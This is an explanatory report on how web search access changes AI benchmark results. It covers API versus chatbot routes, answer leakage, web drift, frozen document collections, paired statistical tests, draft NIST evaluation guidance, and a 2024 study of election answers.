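"Search off" also meant only that the researchers didn't select ChatGPT's search tool. ChatGPT can search automatically by default, but it probably didn't here, because none of these answers cited a web page.

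Even with search on, the API and ChatGPT searched differently. On SafetyBench, the API cited at least one source in 73.9% of its answers and ChatGPT in 60.6%. On BBQ, ChatGPT cited sources more often. For the average question, only 4% of the pages cited by either route were cited by both. These differences help explain why search lowered the API's SafetyBench score by 7.9 points and ChatGPT's by only 1.5.

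### Two ways to split one gap

Imagine that the researchers had tested only the closed-book API and ChatGPT with search, as in the herbarium experiment. On SafetyBench they would have seen a gap of 4.1 points:

88.5 − 84.4 = 4.1

The two missing set-ups offer two ways to explain it. One is to change the route first and then turn on search:

(88.5 − 85.9) + (85.9 − 84.4) = 2.6 + 1.5

By this account, moving from the API to ChatGPT costs 2.6 points and search costs another 1.5, so the route is the main cause. The other way is to turn on search first and then change the route:

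(88.5 − 80.6) + (80.6 − 84.4) = 7.9 − 3.8

In this calculation, search accounts for a 7.9-point drop, and moving to ChatGPT recovers 3.8 points. The search effect is five times as large as in the other calculation, and the effect of the route is in the opposite direction. Both calculations are correct, and both give a total of 4.1 points.

The two methods disagree because search did much less harm in ChatGPT than through the API. The difference between the two effects of search, 7.9 − 1.5 = 6.4 points, is larger than the gap itself and unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). On BBQ, where search had a similar effect on both routes, the methods nearly agree. Search accounts for 3.2 points of the 6.0-point gap by one method and 4.1 by the other.

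Adding search lowered SafetyBench scores by 7.9 points through the API and 1.5 points in ChatGPT. The average, 4.7 points, describes neither route well. A developer deciding whether to add search to an API request would want the API figure, and someone deciding whether to select Search in ChatGPT would want the ChatGPT figure.

Comparing only two set-ups can't provide either number. In the herbarium experiment, ChatGPT placed 16 of the 25 records within 10 km and the closed-book API placed 10. If the API with search would also have placed 16, search could explain the whole lead. If it would have placed only 10, the lead would have come from something else in ChatGPT, or from the way ChatGPT searches. Search is still a likely cause because it helps so much on other factual questions, but the two results fit either case equally well.

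## What changes when a test is run on the live web?

A closed-book score depends on the model, the questions and the settings, so an evaluator who keeps the same checkpoint can repeat the test a year later and expect much the same result. Once the model can search, the score also depends on the search engine and the state of the web that day. The same model might locate a village correctly in March because its search tool returned a gazetteer entry, then get it wrong in June because the gazetteer's website had started blocking bots.

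Running a test on the live web can make search look more or less useful than it is. If the test's answers are online, a model with search can copy them, which inflates its score. If a fact has changed since the answer key was written, a model with search may find the new answer and be marked wrong, while a model without search that gives the old answer is marked right.

### Finding the test instead of the fact

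Answer leakage means that a test's questions and answers are online, where a searching model can find them. Search is meant to find pages that contain answers, so a gazetteer entry is a legitimate source for a village's coordinates. A copy of the test that lists those coordinates is not legitimate, because people won't have an answer key for their own questions.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often this happens. They ran three Perplexity search products on SimpleQA, on the science test GPQA and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. They logged every source the products retrieved and checked those sources for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. They found copies for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.9–4.2% of GPQA questions and 1.0–1.2% of SimpleQA questions.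 The paper's summary figure of about 3% is therefore too high for SimpleQA, the closest of the three to factual lookup.

The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and asked the affected questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means percentage points, the effect on the whole of HLE is small:

0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points

Half a point can decide first place in a close ranking, but the effect of search is far larger. Search roughly tripled the HLE score of the most thorough of the three products and more than doubled its SimpleQA score.

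The check probably missed some leaks, because it looked only for Hugging Face addresses that contained the test's name. To look for other leaks, Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each test's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, which may be because the filter removed copies on other sites, or just because it removed useful ordinary pages that were newer. Pages without a recorded date could also get through the filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that search engines' date filters aren't reliable enough for tests that simulate a past date.

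The amount of leakage also depends on the search tool. When the team tested Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models with their makers' own search tools, the models almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect that some of these tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, a technical improvement to a search tool could increase leakage.

### How much do leaked answers raise scores?

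Leakage can be much more common on older tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six medical tests, mainly with an agent from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, where some of the researchers work. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened a page containing the test answer for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%).

The agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right and about 85% of the rest, for a total of 87%. If it had done only as well on the leaked questions as on the others, its score would have been about 85%. Search raised the agent's score on this test by 15 points, so leaked answers may account for two or three of those points. This is a rough estimate, because the leaked questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

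The paper's headline figure, that leakage inflates scores by up to 4%, comes from the medical and chemical part of HLE. It seems to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those where no suspicious web address appeared in the search results (20.8%). But the agent found an actual answer for only three of the 149 questions, so copying can explain at most two points of the four-point difference unless the detection missed some cases.

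A high rate of leakage doesn't always mean a large effect, either. On 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60. Yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can hardly have helped. Two other products, one of them Valyu, had leakage rates of 9% and 0% respectively. Valyu seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, and its rate was 78% on a different test built from PubMed articles.

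This last figure may not count as leakage, since the articles are also the proper source for the answers. The herbarium experiment has the same ambiguity, because a specimen's GBIF entry is a genuine record that a curator would want to find, but it also contains the answers used for scoring.

### Questions the model could already answer

A model's weights can also contain a test's answers, which raises the closed-book score and makes search look less useful. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) checked BrowseComp for this, a test of obscure facts that people usually need many searches to find. Without tools, one model still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. It may have seen the answers in training or worked them out from general knowledge.

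The study then introduced 335 new questions, each depending on a fact from the previous 90 days. No model scored above 2% without tools. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both. Newly written questions like these protect well against both kinds of leakage, but only for a while. The questions are now public, and newer models will have trained on text about the events.

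### Changing pages and changing answers

Drift is the gradual change of the web and of the facts themselves. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated its effect by saving one set of agent outputs and grading it three times, with a wait between gradings. The test has 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a backpacking bag for under $75, and the grader checks an agent's claims against the live versions of the pages the agent cites.

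| When graded | Mean score |
|---|---|
| At once | 68.98% |
| After 20 days | 63.01% |
| After 30 days | 61.42% |

The same outputs scored 7.6 points lower a month later because prices, review counts and availability had changed. When the researchers instead reran three agents 30 days later and graded the new work promptly, they saw no systematic decline. A delay between answering and grading can therefore look like a difference in quality.

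Answers change fastest in fields like finance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *LiveSearch* that the correct answers to 70% of their financial questions changed over three consecutive days. They therefore store a small program with each question instead of a fixed answer. The program fetches the current figure from a professional data service every day, and the evaluator grades each reply against that day's figure.

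A village's coordinates change far less than a share price, so drift in the answers should matter much less for place names. Some drift remains, as the relocation of central Kiruna shows. For FACTS Search, the search part of Google's suite, Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if three people agreed that its answer was unlikely to change within five years.

Even when the correct answer stays the same, the search results that lead to it can change. *VistaHop* (2026), a test that combines images with web search, warns that results vary with time, location and provider. New pages appear, old ones disappear and rankings shift. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that anti-bot measures such as CAPTCHAs interfere with automated tests and will probably become stricter.

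Location and language can affect which place a model finds. A search for a New Zealand village from a server in Texas might rank an American town of the same name first. The news test by Suzgun and colleagues used US servers, which may have had a similar effect on its Hindi questions. It is unclear how much location alone affects accuracy on factual lookups.

Evaluators can reduce these problems but not remove them. *VistaHop* records the provider, the time, the queries and the ranked results, so others can at least see what a model had to work with. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) uses tasks whose information is available on several websites and rarely changes. The paper still acknowledges that its evaluation scripts, which also use the live web, may break.

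### "Search on" means different things

When an evaluator switches on each company's built-in search, every model gets different pages. In Kale's test, GPT-5 used OpenAI's search and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used Anthropic's, so GPT-5's lead of about four points on older facts could have come from the model or the search tool. The search tool may account for much of that lead, since GPT-5.4's accuracy depended heavily on which search tool it used.

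Similar total scores can also hide differences. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on 100 hard questions with three commercial search services, keeping the prompt and the program for opening pages the same.

| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions where the search results already supported the right answer | 30 | 16 | 16 |
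| Questions where the model tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |

The totals are almost identical, but the model answered only ten questions correctly with all three services. It answered another 12 correctly with two services and 22 with just one, so at least one service led to the right answer on 44 questions. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each service had a single run. The runs were also done one after another, so the web could have changed slightly in between.

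The search services returned different amounts of text. Brave's results for a typical question came to about 7,800 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 2,700 for Firecrawl. This may explain why Brave's results more often supported the answer before the model opened a page. Even with that support, the model could still answer incorrectly. When asked how many seasons of a TV contest the singer Blake Shelton had won during a certain period, it answered nine, his lifetime total. One snippet listed the five relevant wins, but the snippets around it gave the lifetime total.

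A test's set-up also includes how many searches the model may run. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models through one API, runs BrowseComp on the same model with different search providers and search budgets. Its best result by August 2026 was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5 at high effort with Perplexity's search and a budget of 25 turns. That score reflects the search provider and budget as well as the model.

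### One search tool for every model

The simplest remedy is to give every model the same search tool. FACTS Search does this with Brave's search API and gives each model the same description of the tool. Google keeps 994 of the test's 1,884 questions private, which should limit leakage.

One of its multi-step questions asks in which month of 2017 European regulators granted special status to a drug that the question identifies only by its database number. To make sure the questions required search, Cheng and colleagues removed every one that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without it.

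With the same tool, Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of questions correctly, GPT-5 77.7% and GPT-5.1 62.4%. A setting such as reasoning effort might explain why GPT-5 beat its successor by 15 points, but a better search engine can't, since both used the same tool. GPT-5 also searched more, averaging 4.3 searches per question compared with 3.3 for GPT-5.1. But more searching doesn't always produce a better score, since Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with an average of only 3.4.

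Giving every model the same search tool doesn't make the questions neutral. For one group of questions, the researchers discarded any that a Gemini model could answer with ordinary web search. For another, they asked writers to check that an older Gemini model had failed. This filtering may make the test harder for models similar to those used as filters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was used for the last filter, scored lowest of the fifteen models.

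The bigger drawback is that a model may not have been trained with the shared tool or may work poorly with it. If a model works best with its maker's search, a test with another tool would underestimate the performance customers get. Gemini users, for example, get Google's search results, so a score obtained with Brave's doesn't reflect their experience. The shared tool also still searches the live web, so two runs a month apart can differ for all the reasons above.

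### A frozen collection of documents

The second remedy is to replace the live web with a fixed set of documents that every model searches. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built one from BrowseComp. OpenAI's o3 first searched for pages that supported each known answer. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking those pages and finding others where needed. The team also added pages that looked relevant but didn't support the answer. The finished benchmark has 100,195 documents and 830 questions.

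Because the documents stay the same, an evaluator can change the retriever, the program that picks documents for a query, and keep everything else the same. The team compared BM25, which matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder that matches by meaning.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
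| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.7% |

GPT-5 gained 14 points from the better retriever while making slightly fewer searches. The ranking also changed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro falling from third of these seven models with BM25 to last with the encoder. An evaluator who tested only one retriever could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model searches better.

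When the researchers also skipped retrieval and gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question, it answered 93.5% correctly. The same model can therefore score from 15% to 93% on the same questions, depending on how well the retrieval system finds the documents.

A frozen collection also allows experiments that are impossible on the live web. *LiveBrowseComp* removed every supporting document from this collection and let six models search the rest. On average, they answered 6.2% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without search. Many of the remaining documents were chosen to mislead, so an ordinary failed search may do less harm. Still, the result suggests that searching can lead a model to drop a correct answer when it finds nothing to confirm it, which could happen with a village missing from the gazetteer.

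Researchers still use the collection. *CORE* (November 2026), a study of search agents, ran all 830 questions on it and also used a version that searches a separate set of 553 million documents, which is closer to the scale of the web.

### What the controlled tests leave out

A collection of 100,000 documents is much easier to search than the web, and its makers made sure it contained the answers. To do so, they dropped 436 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, mostly because o3 found no usable evidence, a page wouldn't download or students couldn't confirm the answer. These may be the kind of questions that live search struggles with.

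Chen and colleagues tested whether the size of the document collection mattered by adding millions of ordinary web pages. They describe the larger collection as about ten times the original, but they count 9,771,311 documents in it, nearly a hundred times the original number. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the encoder's lead over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. The researchers correctly conclude that the ranking of the retrievers held, but the size of the lead clearly depended on the collection. They tested only two models this way, and both scored low.

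Frozen pages also lack much of what makes the live web difficult. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that controlled environments make tests easier to repeat but are less complex than real websites, and *The Hard Part Comes After Search* uses the live web for a similar reason. A saved collection never blocks a visitor or changes its rankings. It also becomes less like the current web every month, so it can't test whether a model finds recent information.

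For place names, a dated copy of a gazetteer such as GeoNames could serve as a cheap frozen collection. Every model would search the same records, and an evaluator could delete a village's entry to test whether the model reports that it can't find the village. A good score would show that the model can pick the right record and copy it correctly, but not whether ChatGPT would find that record when searching the whole web.

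## How should evaluators control for tool access when comparing models?

Evaluators should set search access according to what they want to measure. They should turn search off to measure factual recall, and give every model the same search tool to measure how well models use search. They should test the chat product with its default settings to measure what the public gets. The choice can greatly change the gap between models. In one comparison of four models, the best and worst were 48 points apart without search and 6 points apart with it.

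### Matching the test to the question

Suppose a museum is choosing a model to help locate old specimens. If the model will run offline, only the facts in its weights matter. If the museum plans to connect the model to a gazetteer, it needs to know which model picks the right records. If curators will type labels into a chatbot, the museum should test that chatbot.

| Question | Suitable test | Why other tests can mislead |
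|---|---|---|
| What does the model know? | API, search off | With search on, a model can copy an answer it never learned |
| How well does it use search? | API, one search tool for every model | With each company's own tool, a better search engine can look like a better model |
| What do users receive? | Chat product, default settings | An API test leaves out the product's hidden instructions, routing and automatic searches |

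The default settings matter for the last question because an evaluator who selects Search in ChatGPT before every question will miss the cases where the product would have answered from memory.

Developers often also want to know which company's model and search tool work best together. To find out, they should test each model with its maker's own search tool.

### Four models with and without search

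Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) shows how much the choice of test can matter. Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI systems, asked four models 1,329 questions about news events from May to December 2025. Each model answered with and without a search tool from You.com.

| Model | Search off | You.com search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.71% | 84.82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.68% | 79.23% |
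| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.05% | 80.66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80% | 79.20% |
| Gap between best and worst | 47.91 points | 5.62 points |

With search, DeepSeek V4 Flash did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 5, but without it, Claude answered three times as many questions correctly. Someone who saw only one set of results might conclude that the models know about equally much, or might rule out DeepSeek for a product with search.

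GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 were also tested with their makers' built-in search tools. GPT led Claude by 26.0 points without search, by 5.6 points when both used You.com, and by 2.4 points when each used its maker's tool. All three figures are correct, but reporting only the 26-point lead would mislead anyone choosing a model that can search.

GPT ranked first and GLM last both with and without search, and only the two models in the middle switched places, so Braintrust goes too far in claiming that the ranking without search didn't predict the ranking with it. A nontrivial gap also remained with search. With You.com, GPT failed 15.2% of the questions and GLM 20.8%, so GPT had about a quarter fewer failures.

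Much of the closed-book gap probably reflects how recent each model's training data was. Without search, GPT correctly answered 64% of the questions about May events but only 34% of those about December events. Search therefore helped more with newer events, adding 53 points to GPT's score for events eight to nine months old and 18 points for events 14 to 16 months old. A village's coordinates don't depend on recent news, so a test on place names could produce a very different gap.

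GLM's 2.8% is harder to interpret because its closed-book score was hardly any better on older events, and Braintrust doesn't separate declined answers from wrong ones. GLM may have known very little about these events, or it may have declined questions that another model would have guessed at.

### How reliable is the Braintrust test?

The design has several strengths. Every model received the same questions and prompt, and could search up to five times per question. Braintrust recorded the searches, and the questions and code are public, so others can repeat the test. Models skipped the search in only 126 of the 13,290 cases where they could use it, so nearly all the results with search come from models that searched.

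Braintrust ran each condition only once, so some answers could change in a second run. All the questions were about news, and the You.com tool returned up to five news results and up to five ordinary web results, so a search tool without a separate news feed might have done worse.

Braintrust also has a commercial interest in the subject. In the article, it invites readers to sign up for its software or book a demonstration, and recommends You.com as the first choice for questions about recent events. It doesn't say whether You.com paid for the test or helped with it. This is a bigger concern for the comparison between You.com and the built-in tools than for the finding that search narrowed the gap between models.

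Kale's results on older facts support that finding. The gap between the best and worst of four models on those facts shrank from 34 points without search to 16 with it, although each model used its own company's search tool.

But search doesn't always narrow the gap between models' scores. On the very hard questions in Chen and colleagues' frozen collection, seven models using the same retriever scored between 29% and 70%. Few models could have answered many of those questions from memory, so most of the differences came from search. Search probably narrows the gap when one or two simple searches can find the missing fact, and widens it when the model needs a long series of good searches.

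### A protocol

The following steps are for an evaluator who wants to know how much search helps two models find the coordinates of 200 villages. Most of the steps would work for any factual lookup.

1. Write down the question and the main measure before starting. For villages, the measure might be the share of answers within 5 km. Choosing the distance after seeing the results would make it easy to pick the one that favours a particular model.

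2. Record the exact model identifier, the company serving the model and the date. Some identifiers name a dated version, while others can point to a new model later. Wang and colleagues used both kinds: gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 and gpt-5.3-chat-latest. The company matters because several firms may offer the same open model with different limits on text length, or in a compressed form that performs worse.

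3. Run each model through the API with search off and with search on. If the question is about a chat product, test that too, with search on and off if possible. All four set-ups together show whether search has the same effect on both routes.

4. Keep the prompt, search tool, number of results, search limit and reasoning effort the same. Even the number of results can matter: Claude Sonnet 5 gained 3.2 points when Braintrust raised the limit from five web and five news results to twenty of each. The prompt should also give the same instructions about guessing with search on and off.

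5. Log every search, including the query and the results, and note whether the model searched before each answer. Questions on which it chose not to search should stay in the main score. Models may skip the search on questions they find easy, so removing those questions would leave a harder set than the one in the closed-book test.

6. Run all the conditions at about the same time. Wang and colleagues did this by having their software hold every chatbot and API session until all the prompts were ready. A simpler method is to run the conditions in alternation, a few villages at a time, so that a change in a model or on the web affects them all.

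7. Ask every question several times in each condition. Three to five runs are enough to show whether a model's answers are stable, though not to measure the stability of any one answer precisely.

8. Grade every answer in the same way, and count right, wrong and declined answers separately. Accuracy should be the share of all questions, including declined ones, that the model got right.

Built-in search tools make the fifth step harder. Braintrust notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs return the queries and the cited pages, but not the passages the model read. If a model gives the wrong coordinates, the evaluator may not be able to tell whether the search tool returned a bad passage or the model misread a good one. In a chat product, citations may be the only sign that a search took place. With a shared tool, the evaluator can save everything the model received.

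The search limit could also affect which of two models scores higher, if they differ mainly on questions that take many searches. With You.com, GPT-5.6 Terra searched five or more times on 97 of the 1,329 questions and got only 49% of those right, compared with 91% of the questions on which it searched once. Those 97 were probably harder. A lower limit would have ended some of these attempts early, and a higher one might have produced a few more correct answers.

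### Preparing and checking the test

Evaluators often adjust a prompt until the model does well, for instance by adding "search if you are not sure". If they do this on the same villages they use for the final score, the prompt may suit those villages unusually well. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes of its kind. It suggests saving 20–30% of the questions for the final test and using the rest to adjust the set-up.

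Following that split with 25 places would leave only five to seven for the final score. The International Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and stresses that the number of questions matters more. An evaluator with 200 villages could instead write 20 extra questions for testing prompts and keep all 200 for the final score. Trying a few of the extra questions before the full run would also help catch simple problems, such as a search tool that returns nothing.

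Evaluators also need to check the grader. Braintrust used a language model to grade answers, and compared its decisions with those of a program that looked for the exact expected text. The program rejected 6,548 answers that the language model had accepted, and accepted 52 that the language model had rejected. In one of those 52, Claude was asked for the difference between two visa periods. It answered that both were 15 days and the difference was zero. The right answer was 15 days, so the program found the expected text and marked the answer correct.

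Coordinates are easier to grade because a program can calculate the distance from the reference point, though it has to read "41.29° S" and "-41.29" as the same latitude. Wang and colleagues removed the formatting from chatbot answers before grading so it wouldn't affect the score. People then reviewed 1,280 of the graded answers and agreed with the automatic result 98.7% of the time.

If every model gives the same answer and it doesn't match the answer key, the key may be wrong. In Braintrust's test, the key listed a gain of three seats for the Dutch party Forum for Democracy, but every set-up found that the party had risen from three seats to seven, a gain of four.

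Benchmark papers often leave out details that others would need to repeat the tests. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored well-known papers on how fully they described their tests. The eight papers on AI agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, and none gave the cost of running the models. Only one person did the scoring, so the exact average is uncertain. When two papers report different scores for the same model and benchmark, missing details like these can make it impossible to find out why.

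### Testing whether a gap is due to chance

When two set-ups answer the same questions, the evaluator needs to know each set-up's total score and how many questions each got right that the other got wrong.

In the herbarium experiment, GPT-4o placed 16 of the 25 records within 10 km in ChatGPT and 10 through the API without search. ChatGPT may have gotten all ten of the API's successes right, plus six more. The same totals would also result if ChatGPT got eight records right that the API missed, and missed two that the API got right.

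A paired test, known as McNemar's exact test, looks only at the records on which the results differed. If neither route were really better, each of those records would be equally likely to favour ChatGPT or the API, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. For six against none, it is:

2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03

For eight against two, the calculation has to include splits of nine against one and ten against none:

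2 × (1 + 10 + 45) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.11

Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that a result isn't just chance. By that standard, the first version of the experiment would pass and the second would fail, even though the scores are the same.

| Only ChatGPT right | Only the API right | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 9 | 0.31 |

The last row is the most extreme split that fits the published totals. Readers can't tell which row applies without the paired results, so evaluators should publish them, ideally as a file with one line per question. The 0.05 threshold is only a convention, and a p-value of 0.07 is not much weaker evidence of a difference than 0.03, but 0.31 would be very weak evidence.

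Braintrust does publish its paired counts for You.com and built-in search.

| Model | Only You.com right | Only built-in search right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 117 | 69 | below 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 102 | 96 | about 0.7 |

The difference is very unlikely to be chance for GPT, but it could easily be chance for Claude. Claude's two totals were within half a point of each other, yet the search tools led to different outcomes on 198 questions.

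A low p-value doesn't show what caused a gap, so even a split of six against none wouldn't prove that search produced ChatGPT's lead.

To find out whether search helps one model more than another, evaluators should compare the two models' gains directly. Checking whether each gain has a p-value below 0.05 isn't enough, because one can pass and the other fail even when the gains are almost the same size. Braintrust compared the gains directly and found that You.com search raised GLM-5.2's score by 42.2 points more than GPT-5.6 Terra's (95% interval 39.0 to 45.5).

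### Using repeated runs

In one setup that Encarnación and colleagues tested, the model's three answers were inconsistent on about 21% of the questions, so a single run can be misleading.

Repeated runs also help check comparisons between routes. Encarnación and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT's answers differed from the API's and compared that with how often each one's answers differed between runs. If ChatGPT's answers differ from the API's no more often than they differ between two ChatGPT runs, ordinary variation may explain the difference.

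Repeating questions doesn't replace asking new ones, however. Asking about 25 places five times each produces 125 answers but still covers only 25 places. If the evaluator treats the answers as if they covered 125 separate places, the p-value will usually be too low. A better method is to calculate the share of correct runs for each place and compare these shares between the two conditions.

One way to get a confidence interval for the gap between the two conditions is a paired bootstrap. With 200 villages, a program draws 200 at random from the list, allowing repeats, and calculates the gap on those villages. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the gaps gives the interval. Both conditions must use the same villages in every draw, or one could get an easier set.

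### How many questions are enough?

The number of questions needed depends on the size of the gap and on how many answers change. For a paired test, a useful approximation is:

N ≈ 7.85 × d ÷ g²

N is the number of questions, g is the accuracy gap, and d is the share of questions that one set-up gets right and the other gets wrong. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 0.05 threshold.

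| Gap | Questions with different results | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 points | 40% | about 55 |
| 10 points | 20% | about 160 |
| 5 points | 15% | about 470 |
| 3 points | 15% | about 1,300 |

The first row matches the herbarium experiment if the split was eight against two. That experiment would have needed about 55 records, more than twice as many as it had. A test of 200 villages could detect a gap of ten points fairly reliably, but would often miss one of three points. The evaluator can use a small trial run to estimate how many answers will change.

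Based on Braintrust's counts, detecting GPT's 3.6-point gap between You.com and built-in search would take about 840 questions, so 1,329 was enough. Detecting Claude's 0.45-point gap would take about 57,000. Few evaluators would want to pay for that many, and such a small difference would rarely affect a decision.

Encarnación and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 197 questions to detect a "small" difference. Their measure of a small difference, a Cohen's h of 0.2, means about ten points when accuracy is near 50% and about seven points when it is near 90%. The figure of 197 matches the formula for comparing a single percentage with a fixed target:

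7.85 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 197

Comparing two separate groups of questions would take about twice as many in each group. Encarnación and colleagues used the same questions in every set-up, so the number they needed depended on how many answers changed between set-ups. They describe 197 questions as a minimum and don't claim it was enough for every comparison. ChatGPT and the API differed by only two or three points in their study. Detecting a difference that small would usually take far more questions, though their repeated runs helped somewhat.

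### What does the US draft guidance say about tools?

In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency NIST, released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. The guide covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results.

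Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that CAISI considers internet access a particularly consequential tool choice, because models may look up a test's answers online. CAISI also advises evaluators to compare models fairly, make tests resemble real use, and control costs.

These aims can conflict. Turning search off makes it easier to compare what models know and prevents them from finding a leaked answer key. But if the public will use the model with search, a closed-book test doesn't resemble real use. Evaluators can resolve this by deciding what the test is for, which CAISI also asks them to write down at the start.

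CAISI encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Readers could then run a paired test. The Princeton researchers argued that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats them mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. They used five runs per task in their own research. Two models could have the same average score even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time.

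NIST doesn't appear to have finalised the guide by early December 2026. Its list of the centre's updates shows no final version, though this is weak evidence because the list doesn't clearly show the January draft either. The International Network's guide, published in July, still linked to the January draft. The centre, now called CAISSI, released another draft on 24 November, but that one, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers a different subject. Evaluators can use the January draft as advice, but shouldn't describe it as a final US standard.

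The International Network, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, based its guide on the US draft. The guide recommends turning off internet access "where not essential", which suits a closed-book test. A test of search needs that access, and the guide leaves most questions about testing agents and their tools to other documents. Its advice on comparing models is more useful. It recommends that evaluators always grade answers the same way, but whether every model should have the same prompt and settings depends on the purpose of the test.

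### Cost and limits on testing chat products

API tests are fairly cheap for short questions. At Braintrust's average costs, running all 1,329 questions with You.com search came to about $55 for GPT-5.6 Terra and $99 for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude with its built-in search came to about $153. At that rate, three runs of 200 villages would cost less than $70, though longer searches could cost more.

Chat products are slower to test because they aren't designed for thousands of automated questions. Wang and colleagues limited their software to 150 questions every three hours, and waited two hours whenever they hit a product's rate limit. At 150 questions every three hours, five runs of 200 questions take 20 hours. Five runs of their six general benchmarks, which originally had 28,659 questions in total, would have taken about 119 days of continuous testing for one chatbot, so they used a shortened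 set of 858 questions, which would take less than four days.

The companies' terms of use can be a bigger obstacle than the cost. In 2025, OpenAI's terms prohibited users from extracting output automatically, and Anthropic's consumer terms prohibited access by bots or scripts except through an API key or with the company's permission. Evaluators should read the current terms for their type of account before they automate a chatbot, and ask for permission if necessary. Slowing a script down or sending its requests through several IP addresses may keep it from being blocked, but doesn't change whether the terms allow it.

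Anti-bot measures can also affect the results. If a product blocks a request or shows an error page, the evaluator should record a technical failure, not a wrong answer. Failures may be more common when the product searches for a long time, so leaving them out could remove the hardest questions. The evaluator should retry the failed questions and report how many still fail.

For a small test, people can enter the questions by hand, as the herbarium researchers did. Fifty villages with three runs each would mean 150 entries, or about five hours of work at two minutes each. The evaluator could run all 200 villages through the API and use the 50 to check whether the chat product behaves similarly. By the approximation above, 50 villages would be enough to detect a very large gap, but not a difference of a few points.

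## How should a gap between chatbot and API results be reported?

A fair report gives the model and date for each result, whether the model could search, and what counted as an error. Without these details, readers may attribute a difference to search when it came from a newer model or a new safeguard. They may also mistake a model's error rate when answering from memory for the error rate of a product. A 2024 dispute over AI answers to voters' questions involved several of these problems.

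### 130 answers about voting

In January 2024, more than 40 election officials, AI experts and journalists met at Columbia University to judge how well five models answered questions that American voters might ask. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the non-profit newsroom Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, organised the test. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reported the results.

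The organisers' software sent each question to all five models through APIs. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* lists the versions as GPT-4-0613, Claude 2, Llama 2, Mixtral and a preview of Gemini Pro. It mentions no search tool, so the models probably answered from their weights. Teams of two to six people checked the answers and voted on them.

The five models gave 130 answers to the 26 questions, and a majority of the team judged 51% of them inaccurate. GPT-4 did best, with five of its 26 answers (19%) inaccurate. Claude was inaccurate nearly half the time, and the other three models more than 60% of the time.

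Seven teams asked a version of "Where do I vote in [zip code]?", and Gemini's answer was inaccurate for six of the seven zip codes. Its answer for 19121, in Philadelphia, was that the zip code had no voting precinct. For others, it listed outdated addresses or ones in the wrong area. According to Angwin and colleagues, GPT-4 did well on these questions because its answers linked to official sources instead of naming polling places. That is sensible for a model without search, since polling places change often.

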